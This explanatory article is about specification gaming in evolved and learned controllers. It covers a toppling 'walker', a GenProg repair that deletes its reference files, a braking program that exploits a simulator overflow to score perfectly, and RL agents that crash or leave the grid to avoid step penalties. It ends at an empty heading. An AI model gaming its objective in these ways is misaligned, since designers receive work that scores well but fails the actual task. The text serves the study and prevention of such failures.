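# Evolved robots and aircraft controllers that exploit gaps in their objectives

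## How an evolved controller is scored and selected

Evolutionary robotics is a way of designing robots, or the programs that control them, by automated search. A computer generates many candidate designs, tests each one (usually in a simulation), scores it numerically, and makes new candidates from altered copies of those that scored well. Engineers have used the same kind of search on flight systems, including the program that brakes an aircraft as it lands on a carrier. Occasionally the search returns a design that scores very well but is useless, such as a "walker" that only falls over, or a braking program that got a perfect score because the simulator recorded its enormous forces as zero. In such cases the search algorithm has usually worked as programmed, and the problem is in how the score is produced.

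### One round of the search

An *evolutionary algorithm* keeps a population of candidates and stores each as a code, for example a list of numbers that sets the length of a leg or the strength of a connection in a small neural network. The first population is usually random. *Evolutionary Robotics* (2015), a review of the field, describes four steps for scoring a robot: turn the code into a body or a controller, put the robot in its environment, observe it as it acts for a while, and compute a number from the observations. That number is the candidate's fitness, and the formula or procedure that produces it is the *fitness function*.

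After scoring the candidates, the algorithm selects parents, favouring candidates with higher fitness. Mutation makes random changes to copies of a parent, and recombination builds a child from pieces of two parents. The algorithm adds the children to the population, removes some older candidates, and repeats the process. It stops when it has run a set number of trials or a candidate has passed a set threshold.

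Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a collection of first-hand accounts from people who run such searches, give an intuitive fitness function for a legged robot: how far it walks before it falls. To use it, a programmer needs some test for walking and some test for falling. Suppose the programmer leaves both out and measures only the distance from the starting line to the foremost point of the body after ten seconds. Suppose too that two numbers describe each robot, its height and the angle through which its legs swing, and that the first population has four members. (The figures are invented.)

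| Candidate | Height | Leg swing | Behaviour | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 m | 20° | walks | 2.0 |
| B | 3.0 m | 0° | topples forward and lies still | 3.0 |
| C | 1.2 m | 5° | shuffles | 0.6 |
| D | 0.8 m | 35° | trips on its first step | 0.9 |

B is effectively a pole. It starts with its foot on the line and falls flat, and its head comes to rest three metres past the line, so it outscores the only robot in the population that can walk.

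Suppose selection keeps the top two, B and A, as parents. A mutated copy of B is 3.4 metres tall and scores 3.4. A mutated copy of A swings its legs through 22 degrees and walks 2.2 metres. Recombination produces a child with B's height and A's leg swing, which takes one short step, topples, and scores 3.2. If B itself survives into the new population, the four scores are now 3.4, 3.2, 3.0 and 2.2. The top two, which both fall over, become the next parents, and the walking line dies out even though the mutated copy of A walks ten per cent farther than A did.

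A very good walker could cover ten metres or more in the time and outscore every pole in the population. But selection compares only the candidates that exist, and as Lehman and colleagues remark, evolution has no foresight. Real algorithms use larger populations, and many occasionally let weaker candidates breed, which would keep walkers in the population for longer, but the poles would still outscore the current walkers.

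### What genetic programming and reinforcement learning change

*Genetic programming* is an evolutionary algorithm whose candidates are computer programs, commonly represented as trees of operations. Mutation can replace a branch of a tree, and recombination can exchange branches between two programs. Selection is unchanged because it uses only fitness and does not depend on how the candidates are represented (TU Dresden lecture slides, 2015). The range of possible results is larger, however, since a program can do anything that its language and machine allow.

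GenProg repairs faulty software by genetic programming and scores each candidate program by the number of test cases it passes. Lehman and colleagues report that MIT Lincoln Labs evaluated it on a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort. The tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because it contained no numbers out of order.

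*Reinforcement learning* typically trains one controller by trial and error, whereas an evolutionary algorithm breeds many. The controller follows a *policy*, a rule for choosing its action from what it senses, and receives a numerical reward for each action. The learning algorithm adjusts the policy to collect as much reward as possible over the whole trial. According to Scholarpedia's *Evolutionary Robotics*, a traditional evolutionary process needs only one overall score per candidate. Reinforcement learning can use more information, because it has a record of which actions came before which rewards.

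The *reward function*, the rule that assigns the reward, still plays the same role as the fitness function, and a programmer can get it wrong in the same way. If the programmer rewards the robot for each centimetre its foremost point advances, the robot is rewarded for three metres for the fall and two for the walk. *Objective* is the general word for both kinds of score.

### Four things that can come apart

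In a successful project what the designer wants, the formula the designer writes down, the measurement that feeds the formula and the simulator that produces the events to measure all agree, so it is easy to run them together. Write *x* for a candidate, *S* for the simulator, *M* for the measurement and *F* for the formula. Then

$$\text{score}(x) = F(M(S(x)))$$

and what the designer wants appears nowhere on the right-hand side.

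Any of the three terms that appear can be wrong while the other two are sound. Lehman and colleagues describe an evolved optical system that outperformed earlier designs by a factor of two, although those designs were thought likely to be optimal. The system met the formal specification, but one of its lenses was over 20 metres thick. The fault was in the formula, because nobody had thought to rule out such a lens.

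Another GenProg experiment used a reasonable formula, which was to minimize the difference between the program's output and the ideal output. The ideal output was stored in text files, and one candidate deleted them. With nothing left to compare against, the test function gave a perfect score to that candidate and all the others. This is a failure of measurement, though the line between that and a flawed formula is not sharp, since one could argue that a better formula would have treated a missing file as an error.

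William Punch's search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms exploited flaws in its simulator. His physicist collaborators supplied a well-vetted model of the forces between the atoms. The search returned very low energies by placing every atom at the same point in space. After the physicists patched the model, the next run violated a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

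Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, make a similar distinction with three levels. The ideal specification is what the designer wants, for example a robot that moves a mug from one place to another within a certain time without breaking anything. The design specification is what the designer builds in, perhaps a formula that rewards distance from other objects and penalises slowness and wrong placement. The revealed specification is what the system does in use. They describe the design specification as a simplified *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the designer cares about. For robots and aircraft, it is useful to divide the design specification further, because a sensible proxy can still fail if the measurements or the simulated physics are wrong.

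Some designers have tested every candidate on a real machine instead of in a simulator. The review *Evolutionary Robotics* cites work in which real Aibo robots, Sony's mechanical dogs, learned to walk by evolutionary methods. But trials on hardware take time and wear out the robot, and a simulation often runs much faster than real time, so most projects use one for at least part of the search. Simulation introduces the *reality gap*, the difference between how a controller behaves in simulation and on the real machine. Every model simplifies, and according to the review, an evolutionary process may exploit features that exist only in the model.

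### Why the search has no access to what the designer wants

Lehman and colleagues compare the fitness function to a horse breeder who chooses which animals to mate. The comparison is imperfect because a breeder who wants fast horses also looks at the horses, and would notice if one had recorded the fastest time by falling down a hill. An automated fitness function reduces each candidate's behaviour to a score, and selection uses only that score. Two candidates with equal scores are therefore interchangeable, even if a person who saw them would judge them differently.

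Much of what a designer wants is never written down. Marc Schoenauer used an evolutionary algorithm to infer the layout of underground rock from the echoes of controlled explosions, with a standard criterion from geology as the fitness function. The layouts scored very well, but an expert saw chaotic piles of polyhedral rocks that nobody with any experience of seismic data could accept. The criterion included none of the knowledge the expert used to reject them. It is safer to think of fitness as a heuristic estimate of a solution's quality, as *Evolutionary Computing*, an overview of the field, describes it.

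So designers usually impose their wishes between runs, by watching the result and, if they dislike it, rewriting the formula, the measurement or the simulator. In the GenProg cases, the researchers updated the fitness function or disallowed certain behaviours, and eventually got properly repaired programs.

*Beyond black-box optimization*, a review of selection pressures in evolutionary robotics, argues that most robot experiments face similar challenges in similar set-ups. It therefore rejects treating the fitness function as a pure black box that each user supplies from scratch. If the review is right, researchers can learn from one another's mistakes, but they can apply those lessons to the search only by changing what it scores or how it selects.

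### Specification gaming, and whether anything is cheating

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines its title term as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". The toppling pole and the empty list both qualify. The term is for behaviour that clearly defeats the objective's purpose, so it does not cover a robot that walks badly because the search has not got very far. Where the objective is a reward, researchers also use the term *reward hacking*.

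A *simulator exploit* is a solution that scores well only because the simulated physics is wrong. The stacked carbon atoms are an example, but the toppling pole is not, since real poles fall over too. Lehman and colleagues put searches that exploit bugs in simulations or hardware in a separate category, unintended debugging, yet they list the carbon example under misspecified fitness functions. Krakovna and colleagues count exploiting simulator bugs as one class of specification gaming.

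Their reason is that a simulator bug reflects a false assumption the designer made, probably without noticing, about the setting in which the objective would apply. A machine that will work in the real world won't encounter the simulator's bugs there, but designers make such assumptions about real settings too. Someone who sets a system to optimise traffic may assume that the routing software has no security holes, and a capable enough optimiser could find one. On this view the simulator is part of the specification. That seems right for understanding why exploits happen, but the narrower categories are more useful for repairing them, since fixing a physics bug takes different work from fixing a badly chosen formula.

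The definition depends on intention, so its boundary is unclear. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo surprised human experts with the 37th move of its second game against Lee Sedol, which proved pivotal. That move was also an unforeseen way of scoring well, but people were pleased with it. Krakovna and colleagues place such moves and the failures on one spectrum, and admit that they have no objective way to tell them apart.

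Writers in this field often say that evolution "cheats". Lehman and colleagues use the word freely, although they also state that evolution lacks intentionality. Nothing in the mechanism could supply a motive, because the pole in the example has no aim, mutation is random, and selection only sorts numbers. One could object that writers who call this cheating are blaming the search for errors in the objective. Krakovna and colleagues similarly blame the misspecified task rather than any flaw in the learning algorithm. They add that, for someone trying to build better algorithms, gaming is a good sign, because it shows that the algorithm can find new ways to do what its objective rewards.

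The objection is correct about where the fault lies, but it does not account for how the search exposes it. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a very good algorithm may find an intricate solution to a slightly wrong objective, where a weaker one would settle for something closer to what the designer intended. The same error can therefore be harmless for years and become serious when somebody runs a stronger search. Lehman and colleagues add that exploiting a loophole is often simpler than doing the task, so a search for higher scores will tend to reach the loophole first. This pattern, also familiar to people who have worked with targets and quotas, is known as Goodhart's law.

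Calling each case an error in the objective can also make it sound more avoidable than it was. Lehman and colleagues warn about hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was once it has happened. A height limit on the walking robots seems obvious once the pole has scored highest. By 2020 Krakovna and colleagues had collected around 60 examples of specification gaming, most of which presumably seemed just as obvious in hindsight.

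## The aircraft arresting controller that overflowed its simulator

The braking program whose enormous forces counted as zero came out of research on software reliability. Engineers sometimes run several versions of a program side by side and use the majority output, so that two correct versions can override a faulty third. This method, called N-version programming, helps only if the versions fail on different occasions. Programmers share training and habits, so even separate teams make some of the same mistakes, and N teams cost close to N times as much as one. Feldt (1998), in *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming*, proposed evolving the versions with genetic programming instead. He would vary the search settings between runs, such as which mathematical functions the programs could use, hoping that programs from different runs would fail on different inputs.

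Robert Feldt, then a researcher at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg, used a machine that stops aircraft on a runway as his test case. An incoming aircraft catches a cable, the cable pulls tape off two drums, and a brake presses on the drums. Feldt evolved the program that a computer uses to set the brake pressure.

### The braking problem

The program has to stop the aircraft as close as possible to a target distance without exceeding any of four limits.

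| Quantity | Limit |
|---|---|
| Tape run out when the aircraft stops | 335 m |
| Force in the cable or tape | 360 kN |
| Deceleration of the pilot | 2.8 g |
| Force on the aircraft's hook | the aircraft's structural limit, which depends on its mass and speed |

Feldt took most of this from a US Air Force specification for portable arresting gear. He lengthened the run from the specification's 950 feet (about 290 m) and added a range of aircraft with masses of 4,000 to 25,000 kg, speeds of 30 to 100 m/s and kinetic energies of at most 8.81 × 10⁷ J.

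Some arithmetic shows why the task is awkward. It treats the force that slows the aircraft as equal to the force in the cable, and ignores drag and engine thrust. A 25,000 kg aircraft reaches the energy limit at about 84 m/s:

$$v = \sqrt{\frac{2E}{m}} = \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 8.81 \times 10^{7}}{25{,}000}} \approx 84 \text{ m/s}$$

To stop it within 335 m the brake has to remove all of that energy over that distance, so the average force is at least

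$$\bar{F} = \frac{E}{d} = \frac{8.81 \times 10^{7}}{335} \approx 263 \text{ kN}$$

That is nearly three quarters of the cable's 360 kN limit, although the pilot feels only about 1.1 g. At the limit, the aircraft would stop in 245 m. A program that let it roll freely for the first 90 m could still stop it, but only by holding the cable at its limit for the rest of the way.

A light, fast aircraft has the opposite problem. At 4,000 kg and 100 m/s it carries less than a quarter of the energy, but the pilot's limit stretches the stop to at least

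$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{100^2}{2 \times 2.8 \times 9.81} \approx 182 \text{ m}$$

A force of about 110 kN already decelerates this aircraft at 2.8 g. The 263 kN that the heavy aircraft needs on average would decelerate this one at 6.7 g.

The right pressure depends on the aircraft's mass, which the program doesn't measure directly and has to infer from how the drum responds. At every 10 m of cable, it receives the length paid out and the drum's turning speed, and uses them to set the pressure for the next 10 m. With 110 kN on the cable, the light aircraft loses about 2.8 m/s over the first 10 m and the heavy one about 0.5 m/s, so a program that compares successive speeds could tell them apart while it still has plenty of tape.

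Feldt ported his department's existing simulator of the system from C to Java. It is a simple mechanical model that calculates position, speed, deceleration and forces, but leaves out hydraulic inertia and tape stretch. It advances in steps of 62.5 milliseconds. An aircraft at 100 m/s covers more than 6 m in that time, so the simulator takes only one or two steps between brake settings.

### A score in which zero is perfect

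Feldt's fitness function adds up penalties on four criteria, one for each limit, so a lower score is better and a perfect program scores zero. If the aircraft runs past 335 m, the program receives a basic penalty of 80 per cent of the maximum for the stopping-distance criterion, plus a "guiding" penalty of up to 20 per cent, in proportion to the aircraft's speed at the 335 m mark. Without the guiding penalty, a program that almost stopped the aircraft would score the same as one that never braked, and selection would have no basis for favouring better programs in the early generations.

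If the aircraft stops in time, the only penalty is small and grows with the distance from the target. Feldt used this linear penalty, with a maximum of 30, in half of his settings. The other three criteria work similarly, and the program's fitness is the sum over all four criteria and all test landings.

*Forcing Software Diversity by Making Diverse Design Decisions* (Feldt, 1998), a follow-up study of the same system, gives the target as 275 m and the usual penalty for breaking a requirement as 1,000. With those values, a program receives 15 penalty points if its aircraft stops at 305 m, and a little over 800 if the aircraft rolls past the 335 m mark at walking pace. The large jump at the limit makes meeting the requirements the top priority, and the small linear term only ranks the programs that already meet them.

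### Near-perfect scores, almost at once

Lehman and colleagues, including Feldt, tell the story of the overflow in a collection of anecdotes and date it to 1997. Feldt thought the problem was difficult and expected the search to need many generations. Instead, it almost immediately returned programs with nearly perfect scores, which braked even a simulated heavy bomber very efficiently.

Feldt was suspicious and first looked for a bug in the evolutionary algorithm, but found none. Reading the evolved programs would have been slow. In the experiment he published the next year, the programs averaged 100 operations and inputs, and the largest had 459. He remarks that such programs are generally hard for people to read. He then suspected the simulator, and found the fault in its calculation of the force when the hook catches the cable. If the force was large enough, the number became too big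 for the memory set aside for it and overflowed, rolling over to zero like an old car's odometer that has passed its highest reading.

The search found programs that braked hard enough to overflow the simulator's force calculation, which sometimes caused it to record zero force. Zero force means no strain on the hook, the cable or the airframe and no deceleration of the pilot, so the program received a perfect score. On a real runway, the same command would have torn something apart, most likely the hook or the cable.

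### Whether the account holds together

Zero force alone cannot explain a perfect score, at least under the rules Feldt published in 1998, because the aircraft would not slow down and would run past 335 m at full speed. The table applies the 1998 rules to a single landing of a 25,000 kg aircraft at 84 m/s, with a maximum of 1,000 for each criterion and the small linear penalty on stopping distance only. The table is a reconstruction, since the 1997 scoring may have been different.

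| What the simulator does | Stopping distance | Cable | Pilot | Hook | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops the aircraft at the target, within every limit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Applies no force | 800 to 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 800 to 1,000 |
| Applies an enormous force and records it correctly | up to 30 | 800 to 1,000 | 800 to 1,000 | 800 to 1,000 | 2,400 to 3,030 |
| Applies an enormous force and records zero | up to 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | up to 30 |

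Among the faulty outcomes, only the last comes near a perfect score. So the simulator must have moved the aircraft according to one value of the force and checked the limits against another. Lehman and colleagues do not spell this out, but their description fits, because they write of programs that braked the aircraft efficiently and of a force that the simulator estimated as zero. Both can be true only if the two values had come apart. (A 1997 scoring rule that ignored stopping distance would also do it, but that would be an odd omission for a machine whose purpose is to stop aircraft.)

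If this is right, the simulated motion may have been roughly correct, since a large enough force does stop an aircraft. Stopping the heavy aircraft within a single time step takes about 34 million newtons, more than 90 times what the cable is allowed to carry, and subjects the pilot to about 137 g. The error would then be in the measurement used in the formula. The record would also have been plainly impossible, because it showed the aircraft losing 88 million joules to a force that did no work.

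Lehman and colleagues title the anecdote "Floating Point Overflow Lands an Airplane", which raises a second difficulty. Feldt's programs could use floating-point numbers, which a computer stores as digits and an exponent. Under the usual standard, a floating-point result too large to store becomes a special value, infinity, which is greater than 360 kN and so should have drawn the full penalty.

An unsigned 16-bit integer rolls over from 65,535 to zero. Most larger values roll over to a number other than zero, which might explain why the simulator recorded zero only "sometimes". In formats that allow negative numbers, an overflow can also produce a negative force, which passes any test that checks only for forces above a limit.

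At least two guesses could reconcile the heading with the story. The simulator may have converted a floating-point force to an integer before storing it, which can turn a huge number into zero or a negative number, depending on the language and processor. Or the calculation may have combined infinities in a way that produces the special value "not a number", for instance by subtracting one from another. Testing whether that value exceeds a limit always gives false, so the check for excessive force would not have detected a problem. Converting "not a number" to an integer in Java gives exactly zero.

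Genetic programming could easily have produced numbers large enough to overflow. All the programs in the published experiment could multiply and divide, and half of the settings also allowed the exponential function. The exponential of 710 is too large for the standard double-precision format, so multiplying an aircraft's speed by ten and taking the exponential would overflow at any speed above 71 m/s.

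It is still credible that something like this happened. The account is first-hand, the mechanism is plausible, and a two-paragraph summary written some twenty years later could easily omit which variable overflowed. But the account doesn't fully explain how a force of zero led to a perfect score, and anyone who uses the case to make a point about simulators should know that the missing step is inferred.

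### What Feldt published at the time

The overflow does not appear in Feldt's 1998 article, which reports a later and much less spectacular set of runs. He varied eight settings, each with two values, including the functions available to the programs, the maximum penalty for excessive deceleration, and whether the test landings were evenly spread or random. He ran a balanced selection of 16 of the 256 possible combinations, five times each. Every run had a population of 1,000 programs and lasted 200 generations. Each program's fitness came from 25 simulated landings, for a total of about five million landings per run. The 80 runs took five days on a large Sun server, without human intervention.

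Feldt then tested the best program from each run on 10,000 landings, spread evenly over 100 masses and 100 speeds for each mass. A program failed a landing if it broke any of the four limits.

| Program | Failed landings out of 10,000 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 392 | 96.08% |
| Average of the top ten | 554 | 94.46% |
| Average of all 80 | 1,299 | 87.01% |
| Worst | 3,609 | 63.91% |

After 200 generations, the best program still broke a limit in about one landing in 25. This is good indirect evidence that the immediate, near-perfect results of 1997 were spurious. Many of the recorded failures were for excessive force on the hook or excessive deceleration, so the simulator was evidently registering large forces by 1998, which suggests that the fault was gone. Neither these papers nor the 2018 account records exactly what Feldt changed.

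The experiment was disappointing as a way of making reliable software. The programs failed on somewhat different landings, but this diversity was greatest among the bad programs. Feldt tried all 120 voting teams of three from the top ten programs, and only 41 failed less often than their own best member. The largest improvement reduced failures from 559 to 444, which was still more than the best single program had. In his doctoral thesis, *Biomimetic Software Engineering Techniques for Dependability* (2002), Feldt concludes that the braking task was too hard for the evolutionary algorithm. He also doubts that people would trust evolved programs they cannot understand.

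In the 1998 article, Feldt warns of the kind of problem that occurred in 1997. He writes that it is crucial for the evaluation environment to be free from errors, because it scores every program and is therefore "a single point of failure" in the development process. This is a serious weakness for his purpose, since voting protects against a fault that one version has and the others lack. If the simulator records huge forces as zero, all the versions can evolve to exploit that error and then vote unanimously for a pressure that wrecks the aircraft.

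The overflow may have prompted Feldt's warning, but he gives no example there, and the point follows from the method even if nothing had gone wrong. He compares the evaluation environment to the written specification in ordinary N-version programming, which all the teams share and which can mislead them all at once.

The follow-up report on 435 further controllers, the 1999 paper on requirements and the thesis's discussion of the experiment do not mention the overflow either. If Feldt wrote the episode down at the time, he most likely did so in the longer technical report behind the article, *An Experiment on Using Genetic Programming to Generate Multiple Software Variants* (1998), or in his licentiate thesis, *Using genetic programming to systematically force software diversity* (1998), to which he refers readers for details of the system. Researchers have little reason to publish a bug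 that they have already fixed, so its absence from the shorter papers is weak evidence against the story. But that absence leaves the near-perfect scores without published figures to support them, unlike the results of the 80 runs.

### Using the failures to question the requirements

According to Lehman and colleagues, the overflow gave Feldt ideas about using evolution to test software and to refine engineers' knowledge of their requirements, and later researchers counted this work among the early contributions to search-based software engineering, the use of search algorithms on programmers' problems. *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases*, Feldt's 1999 paper, gave a more ordinary motive. Some reports found that a defect can take up to 1,000 times as long to find in the field as during requirements work. If a search can produce hundreds of rough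 solutions before anyone has designed a proper one, their failures may show engineers early on which parts of the problem are hard.

He tested 400 evolved controllers, from 25 runs at each of the same 16 settings, on the 10,000 landings. He defined a landing's difficulty as the proportion of controllers that failed it. Mass and speed define a landing, so he could plot difficulty as a map, and three dark regions stood out.

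The first group was light, fast aircraft, for which most programs exceeded the limit on the pilot's deceleration, though often only slightly. Feldt thought it plausible that the programs were not using the aircraft's mass properly. The arithmetic above supports him, because a 4,000 kg aircraft at 100 m/s can stop at 275 m with a steady deceleration of only 1.9 g. It is physically possible to stay within the limit by a margin, so the difficulty must be recognising a light aircraft soon enough.

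Heavy, fast aircraft were the other extreme. Some programs overloaded the hook, and others braked too gently at the start and ran out of tape.

The third region was a series of separate, regularly spaced clusters in the middle of the map where programs overloaded the hook. This pattern came from the way the Air Force specification was written, rather than from the behaviour of real aircraft. The specification gives the maximum hook force only for certain combinations of mass and speed, and the overloads were concentrated just below those points, where the aircraft's energy was highest relative to the permitted force.

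Feldt suggested taking findings like these back to the client. One question was whether the client really wanted a hook limit defined only at certain points, or whether a formula in mass and speed would be wiser. None of the 400 programs exceeded the cable's 360 kN, so perhaps a weaker and cheaper cable would do. Some programs kept the pilot's deceleration down but allowed more overruns, and others did the reverse, so the client ought to decide how to balance the two. The client might accept slightly more than 2.8 g, or might say that light aircraft never arrive at such speeds.

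The suggestion about the hook is the strongest because anyone can check it in the specification. The suggestion about the deceleration limit is weaker. If the programs fail on light aircraft because they don't account for mass, a higher limit would compensate for that defect, and a competent human programmer might not need it.

Feldt acknowledges that the evolved programs had no general memory for storing and comparing earlier readings, and that the map might look different if they had. For him, the central open question is whether the difficulties of evolved programs help predict those that human developers will face. He also notes that two-dimensional problems are unusually easy to map, and that projects seldom have a simulator ready in their early stages.

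No program ever exceeded the cable's force limit, which may mean the limit is generous. But the same result would appear if the simulator could not produce or record a force that high, a possibility Feldt does not discuss. Given the 1997 overflow, an engineer would want to rule this out before buying a thinner cable.

In his 2002 thesis, Feldt applies the idea to everyday programming rather than flight hardware. He describes a prototype workbench called WiseR, which searches for tests that show a developer something new about a piece of code. In his demonstration, a developer wrote a method to return the largest element of a list, and specified that the result must belong to the list and that no element may be larger. Feldt planted a bug that made the code skip the last element. The search first found that the code crashed on an empty list, a case the specification didn't cover, so the developer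 had to decide what the correct result should be. A later test exposed the planted bug with a list of two numbers in which the larger came last.

An empty list had also passed the tests in the GenProg sorting experiment, but WiseR shows the odd case to a person, who can then change the specification. Feldt calls the example somewhat contrived, and it is tiny, but it shows a search finding a gap in a specification as well as a fault in the code.

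### Brake or autopilot, runway or carrier

Feldt's program controlled only the brake pressure, and only after the aircraft had touched down and caught the cable. It did not fly the aircraft, though the heading "Floating Point Overflow Lands an Airplane" can suggest an autopilot.

Lehman and colleagues also put the aircraft on a carrier, whereas Feldt's papers from 1998 and 1999 consistently describe a runway, and their requirements come from the Air Force. The stopping distance of 335 m also fits a runway better, since it is about the full length of a large carrier, where the arresting gear has roughly 100 m to work with. The heavy bombers are hard to reconcile with the published experiment, which ends at 25,000 kg, because those in service in 1997 weighed several times that when loaded. Perhaps the 1997 runs used a different range of aircraft. The carrier is most likely a slip of memory,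 or a simplification for readers who know arrested landings only from films, and it makes no difference to the overflow.

A version in which the aircraft crashes to save effort would be a more serious distortion. Neither Feldt's papers nor the 2018 account describes anything like it. The penalties that Feldt published have no term for effort or fuel, so giving up would not have reduced a program's penalty, and in the overflow the simulated aircraft appeared to stop very efficiently. Under other objectives, a crash can score better than continuing, depending on the relative size of the rewards and penalties, and this can happen even in a simulator without arithmetic errors.

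## When crashing scores better than landing

A controller that learns to land by reinforcement learning usually loses a little reward at every time step, for the fuel it burns or the time that passes, because the designer wants a short, economical flight. A crash ends the trial, or *episode*, and stops these losses, so a controller that flies straight into the ground can outscore one that lands. The popular story about cheating aircraft controllers usually follows this pattern.

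Rewards can add up so that crashing scores better than landing, but there seems to be no documented case of this in an aircraft or a realistic flight simulator. The closest example is a group of simulated search drones that learned to leave their grid immediately because leaving was penalized less than a failed search.

### The break-even point

Let *c* be the cost of each step, *T* the number of steps in a landing and *k* the number of steps before a crash. A landing earns a bonus *B*, and a crash costs a penalty *P*. The totals are

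$$\text{landing} = B - cT, \qquad \text{crash} = -P - ck$$

and the crash scores higher when

$$c(T - k) > P + B$$

The left side is the running cost that the crash avoids. The right side is the penalty plus the lost bonus.

Suppose each step subtracts 1 point, a landing takes 200 steps and earns 50 points, and the aircraft can hit the ground in 20 steps. Crashing avoids the deductions for 180 steps. With a crash penalty of 100, crashing scores −120 and landing scores −150. Raising the penalty to 200 lowers the crash score to −220, so landing scores higher. The two scores are equal at a penalty of 130.

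A crash penalty of 100 is twice the landing bonus and a hundred times the penalty for a single step, but whether it is large enough depends on how it compares with the total step penalty for a whole flight. That total depends on details that seem unrelated to safety, such as the number of control steps per second. If an engineer doubles that number and leaves the rewards alone, crashing avoids 360 steps, and even a penalty of 200 is too small.

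*ReBound* (2026), a paper on fast autonomous driving, explains how Q-learning, a common algorithm, handles the end of an episode. Q-learning estimates the value of an action as the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. If a collision ends the episode, the algorithm drops the next state's value, so everything after the collision counts as zero. That zero is better than the value of continuing when the rewards ahead are mostly negative.

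### Controllers that still land badly

Early in training, few landings succeed. Suppose an attempt succeeds with probability *q* and otherwise ends in a crash at step *T*. Its expected score is −*cT* + *qB* − (1 − *q*)*P*, which beats the quick crash only when

$$q > \frac{c(T - k)}{P + B}$$

| Crash penalty | Quick crash | Certain landing | Success rate above which an attempt pays |
|---|---|---|---|
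| 100 | −120 | −150 | none |
| 200 | −220 | −150 | 72% |
| 1,000 | −1,020 | −150 | 17% |

At a penalty of 200, a controller that lands half the time scores −275 on average by trying to land and −220 by crashing at once. Reliable landing is still the best policy, but the learning algorithm adjusts its current policy, and the easiest way to improve that policy is to crash sooner. Landing attempts then become rarer in the training data, so the success rate is unlikely to reach 72 per cent. The toppling poles in the earlier example displaced the walkers in much the same way.

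Lunar Lander, a small simulated task that is popular for teaching and testing reinforcement learning, supplies some real numbers. According to *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026), its standard reward charges 0.3 for each frame in which the main engine fires at full power. The final frame brings +100 for a landing or −100 for a crash. On those terms alone, a crash beats a certain landing only if it saves more than 667 frames of firing. But if a landing attempt takes 200 more frames of firing than a plunge, the plunge scores better until the controller lands 30 per cent of its attempts. (Lunar Lander also rewards the craft for slowing down, levelling out and approaching its goal, so the true figure will differ.)

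One remedy is to keep the running penalties low until the controller is competent. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Spacecraft Inspection using Illumination* (2023) describes a spacecraft that inspects another, earning 0.1 for each new point it observes and losing 1.0 if it collides. The fuel penalty (*c* in the notation above) starts very small and grows as performance (*q*) improves. If the average share of points inspected falls below 80 per cent, the penalty shrinks again.

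Another is to raise *q* by starting with an easier task. *Curriculum-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Far-Range Rocket Landing* (Chowdhury and Joshi, 2026) trains a simulated rocket in three stages. The rocket first learns to reach a hover point from far away, then to descend softly from close to the pad, and finally to do both in one flight.

### Early exits on record

*DSSE* (Castanares, de Abreu and colleagues, 2023) simulates drones that search a grid for a shipwrecked person, using a map of where the person is likely to be. A drone can move one cell at a time or search the cell it is in, and the simulation has no flight dynamics. In early experiments, a drone lost 1,000 points for leaving the grid, but one that searched and failed to find the person ended with about −2,000. The drones learned to leave immediately, so Castanares and colleagues raised the penalty for leaving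 to 100,000.

Finding the person would have been better than either outcome. In one of their examples, finding the person after 100 of 500 steps is worth 4,000. At that value, searching is better than leaving only if the drone finds the person more than about one time in six, and a drone that has barely started training probably doesn't.

They chose the collision penalty by similar reasoning. It had to exceed the 1,000 that a drone lost for not finding the person, because otherwise the drones "would learn to crash", and they describe setting it at 2,000. This was a precaution rather than something they had observed. (Their summary of the rewards gives 100,000 for collisions and for running out of time too, so it is unclear which values the released software used.)

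A robot arm may have had the same problem. In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026), the tip of the arm has to reach a goal among pillars and loses reward at every step in proportion to its distance from the goal. In preliminary runs, a collision ended the episode, and the policy trained without an extra term for keeping clear of obstacles ended up with a 100 per cent collision rate. The corrected setup let the tip pass through the pillars and penalized it for each step inside one, so that a collision no longer stopped the other penalties.

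The paper treats the collapse as a failure to learn. Colliding to end the episode early would explain it, if the preliminary runs used anything like the published penalty of 0.2. A tip 0.5 units from the goal loses 0.5 at every step, which is more than the collision penalty. But other faults in training could produce the same collision rate.

The clearest demonstration uses a simulated pendulum that the controller has to keep upright. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) assigned a cost to each step and ended the episode if the pendulum tipped too far. This created a false optimum, in which the controller drove the pendulum past the limit to avoid all further costs. Ending episodes early also helped by removing another false optimum, in which the pendulum hung downwards. The paper suggests a penalty for early termination or a bonus for every step before it. It also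 suggests converting the costs into rewards between 0 and 1, so that stopping early can never improve the score.

The sign of the reward alone can cause the problem. *DERAIL* (2020) includes a test with three states, in which a program can alternate between two of them until time runs out or move to the third and end the episode. The best policy is to leave at once if every reward is −1 and to stay if every reward is +1. The test is for imitation learning, in which a program learns from demonstrations and may work out its own reward. *DERAIL* includes it because many implementations wrongly give the final state a value of zero.

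*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) measured both effects in a method of this kind. When the learned rewards were always positive, the program failed every task and every episode ran to the time limit. When they were always negative, it did well on tasks that could end only in success. On a task with several possible endings, where it had to go to a particular door, its episodes were shorter and it succeeded less often than with a mix of positive and negative rewards.

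*Specification Gaming Examples*, a copy of the collection that Krakovna and colleagues maintain, describes a program playing Road Runner that "kills itself at the end of level 1 to avoid losing in level 2". It also lists Feldt's overflow under "Aircraft landing".

Drone researchers know about the hazard. In discussing reward design, *Selfie Drone Stick* (2019), a paper on a quadcopter that takes photographs, warns that a penalty at each time step could encourage the drone to crash to end its episode quickly. The accounts of the search drones and the robot arm are also only a few sentences long, in passages that explain a choice of reward or episode rule. A designer who sees the problem in a preliminary run can adjust the reward or episode rule without reporting it, so the lack of a reported aircraft case is only weak evidence that it never happens.

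### Penalties large enough to cause hovering

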